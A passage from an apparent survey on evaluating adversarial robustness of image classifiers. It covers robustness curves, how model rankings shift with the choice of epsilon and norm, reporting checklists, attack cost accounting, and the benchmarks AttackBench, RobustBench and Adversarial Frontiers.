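A single ε gives only one point of comparison. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed showing the error at every ε instead. For a classifier f, a distance d, and images x with correct labels y drawn from a distribution P, the robustness curve is

$$R(\varepsilon) = P\big(\{(x,y) : \text{there is an } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \text{ and } f(x') \ne y\}\big).$$

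R(0) is the error rate without attack, and the curve never falls as ε grows. Göpfert and colleagues also define a margin curve, which replaces the condition f(x′) ≠ y with f(x′) ≠ f(x). It starts at zero and shows how close images are to a change in predicted label, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

Suppose network A has four test images that need changes of 1, 1, 9 and 9 grey levels to fool it, and network B has four that each need a change of 4. At a budget of 2, A gets half of its images wrong and B gets none wrong. At a budget of 5, A still gets half wrong, but B gets all of them wrong. The accuracy curves cross at 4, so a researcher can make either network look better by choosing the budget ε. Risse and colleagues proved more generally that, given any two lists with no budgets in common, they can construct data and two classifiers such that the first classifier does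 better at every budget on one list and the second does better at every budget on the other.

It also happens with real networks. Risse and colleagues tested five small convolutional networks on CIFAR10 with ℓ∞ attacks. The table shows the share of test images each network misclassified.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60% | 99% | 100% |
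| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training is the best of the five methods at 1/255, but at 8/255 it is the worst of the four that aim for robustness. It is only one point worse than the next method, which could be chance, but the 19-point gap between it and the robust loss is not due to chance. Risse and colleagues used PGD with Foolbox's default settings, so the real errors may be higher. If the attack was weaker against some networks than others, stronger attacks could change the perturbation sizes at which the methods switch rank.

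Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness that Risse and colleagues took from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results at only one ε, which can't show whether the classifiers' robustness curves cross. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) used two robustness curves as its main criteria for image classifiers, and its follow-up, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), kept curves for a larger benchmark.

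The norm can also change which classifier ranks higher. Göpfert and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier, switching norms only stretches or compresses the curve along the ε axis. If the decision boundary is curved, the shape of the curve can change too. In the CIFAR10 tests of Risse and colleagues, a network trained with margin regularisation against ℓ2 attacks beat one trained against attacks in several norms at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, but lost to it at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1.

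An MNIST curve and a CIFAR10 curve are not directly comparable on the same axes because, as with a single budget, the same ε is not equivalent on the two datasets. One option is to divide each dataset's ε by the value at which its undefended network's margin curve reaches 50%. Both undefended curves then reach 50% at 1, and a reader can see how far each defence moves its curve to the right. This applies the fourth scale to a plot, so the baseline attack needs the same care.

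The shape of a curve can also show that a comparison at a single budget would be misleading. Risse and colleagues found that the curve for an MNIST network trained for ε = 0.1 changed slope at about 0.1, which suggests that training had moved errors just past the tested budget. A comparison at 0.1 would make such a network look more robust than it is, whatever the dataset.

### Whether a ranking on MNIST predicts one on CIFAR10

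Methods can rank very differently on MNIST and CIFAR10, so researchers can't rely on quick MNIST tests to find methods that will do well on photographs. The detection rates that Zhang and colleagues copied from DEEPSEC are an example. Besides LID, the rates cover feature squeezing, which checks whether simplifying the image changes the prediction, and MagNet, which measures how much the image differs from normal ones.

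| Share of successful attacks detected | LID | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 10.3% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR10, PGD | 99.9% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 93.9% | 100.0% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR10, Carlini–Wagner | 19.9% | 0.9% | 38.4% |

Under PGD, LID ranks last on MNIST but first on CIFAR10. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, feature squeezing drops from first to last and MagNet rises from last to first. The different values of ε can't explain the Carlini–Wagner reversal, since that attack has no fixed budget. The networks also differed, and DEEPSEC's attack code had faults, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable. But those faults could produce changes this large only if they affected the two datasets very differently.

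PGD's result against feature squeezing on CIFAR10 is especially odd because the detector usually scored attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. Given a random pair of one attacked and one clean image, it scored the attacked image as more suspicious only 16.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A plausible reason is the large budget of 0.1. PGD can push an image so far into the wrong class that simplifying it no longer changes the label, while simplifying a clean photograph near a decision boundary may change its label.

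The logit pairing tests of Mosbach and colleagues are more encouraging. Under their strongest attacks, the five methods ranked in the same order on both datasets. Adversarial logit pairing was first, adversarial training second and the combination of the two third, followed by logit squeezing and clean logit pairing, which take less computation. The order of the top three on MNIST is uncertain, but they were clearly far ahead of the other two. Under the default attacks, the orders differed, with logit squeezing fourth on MNIST and first on CIFAR10. Some disagreements between datasets may therefore disappear once the attacks are strong enough on both.

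Two studies are too few to show how often rankings carry over from MNIST to CIFAR10, and these two tested different kinds of defence. Another reason for caution is that Ding and colleagues found completely different robustness on Fashion-MNIST and on a version of it that shows only the edges of the clothes, both of which are harder than MNIST. A method that ranks well on MNIST is worth trying on CIFAR10, but any claim about its robustness there needs an experiment on CIFAR10.

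### Claims that hold across both datasets

Researchers can safely say that method A beat method B on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and on CIFAR10 at 8/255. On each dataset, the two networks faced the same images, the same budget and, if the researchers did their work properly, an equally strong attack, so the comparison doesn't require 0.3 and 8/255 to be equally hard. If the two methods' accuracy curves cross as ε varies, researchers have to name the budgets and limit the claim to them.

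A paper can also report how much a defence gained over a stated baseline on each dataset. The sizes of gains in percentage points are hard to compare, because they depend on ε even within one dataset. In the CIFAR10 tests of Risse and colleagues, adversarial training reduced the error by 22 points at 1/255, by 31 at 4/255 and by 8 at 8/255. A 20-point gain on MNIST in another study would be larger than the CIFAR10 gain at 8/255 but smaller than the other two. A ratio of median distances avoids the need to choose an ε, provided that the attack has converged on the defended and undefended networks for both datasets.

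Zhou and colleagues' results support a claim of this kind about their attack. With 4,000 queries, its median ℓ2 distance was about 8% shorter than Sign-OPT's on both datasets (1.41 versus 1.54 on MNIST, and 0.24 versus 0.26 on CIFAR10). With 8,000 queries, it was about 2% shorter on MNIST, and both attacks had a median of 0.16 on CIFAR10.

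## Reporting the settings so that others can compare

A typical description of an attack, such as "PGD-20 at ε = 0.031", leaves out the norm, the pixel scale, the step size, the loss, the number of restarts and the choice of images. Adding them takes a few lines in an appendix, and without them other researchers have to guess or rerun the experiment.

### What to report, and why

Most of these items also appear in the checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 for people who test defences.

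1. The norm, ε and the pixel scale. Fractions are safer than rounded decimals. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness tests, gives its CIFAR10 defaults as ε = 0.031 (8/255) and a step size of 0.007 (2/255). But 2/255 is nearly 0.008, so 100 steps total 22.6ε with the decimals and 25ε with the fractions. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, flags seven CIFAR10 entries that used 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.
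2. The reason for that ε. "The same value as RobustBench" is enough if the aim is comparison, and it tells readers that the number isn't a claim about what people can see.
3. The iteration count, step size, restarts, loss and stopping rule. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports PGD-20 and PGD-100 with steps of ε/10, so a reader can work out total step lengths of 2ε and 10ε. The shorter attack has only just enough reach from a random start. Naming the software isn't enough, because defaults differ. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, found that Auto-PGD makes five random starts by default in the ART library and one in its original code. The stopping rule matters for recovery, since an attack that stops at the first error leaves the image close to its old label.
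4. The attack's goal. A targeted attack can miss its target and still cause an error, so its failures don't count as correct labels.
5. The number of images and how the researcher selected them. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) attacked a fixed random quarter of the CIFAR10 test set to save computation, and its scores came out about 0.5 points above RobustBench's for the same networks. Readers can allow for the difference because the paper mentions it.
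6. Accuracy without attack, for the defended network and an undefended one. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 98 defended CIFAR10 networks with undefended ones. On average they scored 12.0 points below the best undefended network on clean images, and 7.6 points below one with the same or a similar architecture. If a defence rejects suspicious images, Carlini and colleagues also ask for a curve of its detection rate against its false alarms.
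7. Whether the attack saw the whole defence. One RobustBench entry kept 71.28% accuracy under a standard attack. It fell to 64.20% when the testers added attacked images made on the network from which its developers had built it.
8. The counts behind every conditional rate. Without them, readers can't tell how precise the rate is.
9. The code and the exact weights used in the test. Carlini and colleagues mention a re-test of several published defences in which rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them. They also recommend a one-line script that runs the full defence on a single image.

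The checklist's first instruction is not to follow the list mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could satisfy all of them, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, among the strongest defences known at the time, didn't satisfy them all. Each item was included because it would have exposed a flaw in some earlier test, so the list doesn't cover defences that fail in new ways. Readers can use a complete report to see how weak an attack was, but reporting the settings doesn't make the attack stronger.

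### A filled-in example

The settings in this table are realistic, but the counts are invented. The defence has a classifier, a detector and a recovery step that relabels flagged images.

| Item | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm, ε and pixel scale | ℓ∞, 0.3, on 0–1 | ℓ∞, 8/255, on 0–1, before normalisation |
| Reason for ε | Comparison with Mądry and colleagues | Comparison with RobustBench |
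| Attack and goal | PGD, any wrong label | PGD, any wrong label |
| Iteration count and step size | 100 steps of 0.075 (25ε) | 100 steps of 2/255 (25ε) |
| Runs from random starting points | 10 | 10 |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy |
| Stopping rule | All steps run; keep the misclassified image with the highest loss | Same |
| Images attacked | 1,000 test images, random, seed published | Same |
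| What the attack saw | Classifier only | Classifier only |
| Correct without attack, undefended network | 993 | 950 |
| Correct without attack, defended classifier | 990 | 870 |
| Clean images flagged by the detector | 50 | 50 |
| Misclassified after the attack, including images already wrong | 100 | 540 |
| Of those, flagged | 80 | 400 |
| Of those flagged, correct label restored | 60 | 300 |
| Correct after the attack, but flagged and given a wrong label | 10 | 40 |
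| Correct final labels under a second attack, on the whole defence | 910 | 500 |
| Passes through the network per image, first attack | 1,010 forward, 1,000 backward | Same |
| Code and weights | Link to the version tested | Link to the version tested |

A reader can calculate the classifier's robust accuracy by subtraction. On MNIST, 1,000 − 100 leaves 900 correct images, or 90.0%. On CIFAR10, 1,000 − 540 leaves 460, or 46.0%.

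For the end-to-end rate, the reader starts with those correct images, removes the ones that the recovery step spoiled and adds the ones it restored:

$$\text{MNIST: } \frac{900 - 10 + 60}{1000} = 95.0\%, \qquad \text{CIFAR10: } \frac{460 - 40 + 300}{1000} = 72.0\%.$$

The recovery rate is 75% on both datasets (60 of 80 on MNIST and 300 of 400 on CIFAR10), so reporting only this rate would make the two results look alike. Readers can also use the counts to calculate the rate's 95% interval, which is about 65% to 83% on MNIST and 71% to 79% on CIFAR10. If the paper had left out the spoiled labels, readers would have assumed failed attacks did no harm and calculated 96.0% and 76.0%.

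The first attack ignored the detector and the recovery step, so its end-to-end figures don't measure the robust accuracy of the whole defence. The second attack targeted both of these as well as the classifier, and left 91.0% of final labels correct on MNIST and 50.0% on CIFAR10. Against an attacker who knows about them, the detector and recovery step therefore add 1 point on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR10, whereas they appeared to add 5 and 26 points under the first attack.

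### Which results to show

A curve of attack success against ε should continue until it reaches 100%. If it levels off earlier, the attack is faulty. Readers can also use the curve to find the result at whatever ε another paper used.

A minimum-distortion attack needs only one run to produce this curve. The researcher sorts the resulting distances, counts how many are below each ε, and can report the mean or median distance with the curve instead of a success rate. PGD needs a separate run for every ε, but Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search on each image. Starting from the full range of 0 to 1, eight halvings narrow the smallest successful ε to about one grey level. With the attack in the example above, that would take about 16,000 passes per image.

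A second plot, of success against iteration count, lets readers judge whether the attack had converged. In the supplement to their 2020 benchmark, Dong and colleagues plotted this for the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR10 at 10, 20, 30 and 40 iterations, but they used 100 iterations for the curve over ε. The plot has to extend to the iteration count used for the main result, or it can't show that the result had converged.

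When a paper uses several attacks, its main figure should use the worst case across attacks for each image. Reporting each attack separately can lead to statements such as "A is more robust against attack X, and B against attack Y", which don't help a reader choose a defence, especially if one of the attacks is weak. Carlini and colleagues also advise against a huge table of near-identical attacks. A few different attacks, each tuned to the defence, are more informative than similar ones such as BIM and PGD.

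### Counting the cost

The number of iterations is a poor measure of computation because some attacks do more work per iteration than others. One step of PGD takes one forward pass, which runs the network on an image to get its class scores, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Some versions of the Carlini–Wagner and FAB attacks compute the gradients of two class scores separately, which takes two backward passes per step.

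Cinà and colleagues therefore counted every pass. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and stopped each one after 2,000 passes per image, enough for about 1,000 steps of PGD. These are some of their CIFAR10 results.

| Attack and library | Forward passes | Backward passes | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞, AdvLib | 1,000 | 990 | 282 |
| BIM, ℓ∞, Foolbox | 999 | 989 | 692 |
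| Auto-PGD, ℓ∞, original code | 775 | 755 | 712 |
| DeepFool, ℓ2, Foolbox | 256 | 255 | 21 |
| DeepFool, ℓ2, ART | 269 | 1,341 | 318 |
| VFGA, ℓ0, AdvLib | 388 | 18 | 106 |

The two versions of DeepFool made about the same number of forward passes, but ART's version made five times as many backward passes. PGD and BIM made almost the same number of each, yet BIM took more than twice as long. Run time depends on the code and the hardware as well as the attack, so it can supplement a count of passes but can't replace it.

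Papers should report the numbers of forward and backward passes separately, include all restarts and any search for settings, and state whether each number is a maximum or an average. For a purification defence, the numbers should also include passes through the purifier, which may take far more compute than passes through the classifier.

### How AttackBench scores an attack

To rank the attacks, Cinà and colleagues needed a score that didn't depend on one ε. For each image, they took the smallest successful change found by any attack in the collection. Together, these distances form the curve of an imaginary best attack. An attack's optimality on one network is

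$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*},$$

where ρ is the accuracy without attack, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best attack fools the network on every image, and A and A* are the areas under the accuracy curves of the tested attack and the best attack, up to ε₀. The score is 1 if the tested attack matches the best one on every image, and 0 if it finds nothing within ε₀.

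The area under the curve is the average distance, with images that were already misclassified counted as 0 and distances above ε₀ counted as ε₀. Suppose a network labels four images correctly, and the smallest changes that any attack finds are 2, 4, 6 and 8 grey levels. Then ε₀ is 8 and A* is 5. If the tested attack needs 2, 4, 8 and 10, its capped average is 5.5, and its optimality is (8 − 5.5)/(8 − 5), or 83%.

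Averaged over five CIFAR10 networks in the ℓ∞ norm, Auto-PGD scored 97.5%, the BIM implementation in the table 94.6%, FGSM 62.9% and Foolbox's DeepFool 46.8%. Scores also depended on the implementation. For ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original code but about 26% in ART, where the five random starts reached the limit on passes before the search could get to smaller budgets. On ImageNet in the ℓ∞ norm, AdvLib's version scored 97% and the original 39.1%, probably because the two use different losses by default.

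Optimality is measured relative to the attacks in the collection, so an attack can score 100% even if all of them miss the same adversarial examples, for instance because the network masks its gradients.

### RobustBench and its fixed budgets

RobustBench ranks defences under common settings so that authors can compare results. It fixes ε and runs AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, on each submitted network. For CIFAR10, ε is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. For CIFAR100 and ImageNet, it is 8/255 and 4/255 respectively, both in the ℓ∞ norm. RobustBench has no ranking for MNIST.

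In April 2026, the top CIFAR10 network in the ℓ∞ ranking had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy without attack. It came from a 2024 paper, and its developers trained it with 300 million extra synthetic images. The ranking's entry for the method of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy, so the best published figure has risen by almost 30 points at the same ε.

The second-placed network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, higher than the leader. It is the leading network with an added component that interferes with gradients, and an attack that approximated the gradient through that component reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest accuracy anyone has found, so *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced it, invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks. A reader who looks only at the AutoAttack column will pick the wrong leader, as Bunzel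 did in naming the second-placed network the most robust.

RobustBench excludes classifiers that use randomness or run an optimisation for each image, because AutoAttack can't test them reliably. This rules out most purification and recovery defences, so papers on these defences can't substitute a leaderboard result for their own adaptive attack.

### Tracing the whole curve

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that leaderboards should replace the fixed ε with the full curve. They built combinations of minimum-distortion attacks that use up to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. Their program starts with an empty combination and repeatedly adds either a new attack or extra passes for one already chosen, whichever raises average optimality the most per pass. They chose the combinations on 17 defended networks and checked them on 13 others, with 1,000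 images for each test.

The larger combinations extend the smaller ones, so a researcher can stop early and reject a new defence if its curve after 4,000 passes is already below an older defence's curve after 12,000. Further passes can only lower the new curve. For the same reason, a researcher can't accept a defence just because it looks good after 4,000 passes, since its curve may still fall.

To rank defences, Scionis and colleagues take the largest distance that any network achieved on each image and call the resulting curve the defence frontier. A network's score, the Defense Optimality Index, is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier. Since each area is an average distance, the index ranks networks by the average change needed to fool them, much as the mean distance recommended by Carlini and colleagues does.

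| | RobustBench | AttackBench | *Adversarial Frontiers* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it ranks | Defences | Attacks | Defences |
| Budgets | One fixed ε per ranking | Whole curve | Whole curve |
| Attack | AutoAttack, plus adaptive attacks if submitted | Each implementation separately | Combinations of minimum-distortion attacks |
| Passes per image | Varies by network | At most 2,000 | 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 |
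| Norms | ℓ∞ and ℓ2 | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ |
| MNIST | No | No | No |

Their main evidence against a fixed ε comes from running AutoAttack at ten budgets. In the ℓ2 norm, 17 of 20 CIFAR10 networks moved at least five places in the ranking, and in the ℓ∞ norm, all ten ImageNet networks moved at least two. Some movement is unavoidable because the ranking follows clean accuracy near ε = 0, while at very large budgets almost every network scores near zero, so the order depends on a few images.

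The result for a CIFAR10 network trained against ℓ1 attacks is harder to dismiss. The network ranks 14th of 20 under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but third by the index. However, such differences in rank are more likely here than among networks with the same training goal, because the ℓ2 comparison includes networks trained for four different norms.

The case against a fixed ε is much weaker for the usual CIFAR10 test at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. AutoAttack and the index rank the 20 networks in almost the same order, apart from three that score zero at that budget. The main exception is the network that the index ranks first. At 8/255 it kept 66.5% accuracy, only 13 of the 1,000 images behind two networks at 67.8%. The area under its curve is larger than theirs, so it must be ahead at some other ε.

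### Why keep one fixed ε

Attacking at a single ε takes less computation when only robustness at that ε matters. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once one of its attacks succeeds, so it used between 192 and 6,691 passes per image on the 13 check networks in the ℓ∞ norm. The 12,000-pass combination of Scionis and colleagues was a slightly weaker test, leaving robust accuracy 0.2 points higher on average at the reference budgets. But the combination takes less computation for a whole curve, because AutoAttack has to start again at every ε.

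A fixed test is also easy to repeat. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and varied attacks. A new CIFAR10 defence tested at 8/255 can be compared with almost a hundred others without rerunning them. The index of Scionis and colleagues is relative to a pool of defences, so old and new scores are comparable only if the pool stays fixed. Their attack combinations also contain no black-box attacks, while AutoAttack includes one. They acknowledge that this omission makes their test unreliable for defences that hide or distort gradients.

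Researchers who use the index also still have to judge which perturbations matter. An average distance gives full weight to robustness at budgets where the image may no longer show its original class. A defence that does well at 40/255 and poorly at 4/255 could outrank one that does the reverse, although few users would prefer the first.

A CIFAR10 paper can report AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 for comparison with the leaderboard, an adaptive attack at the same ε, and a curve covering other budgets. None of the three standards provides a ready-made test for MNIST. The nearest equivalent is ε = 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm, but no leaderboard fixes the other settings, so an MNIST paper has to list them all.
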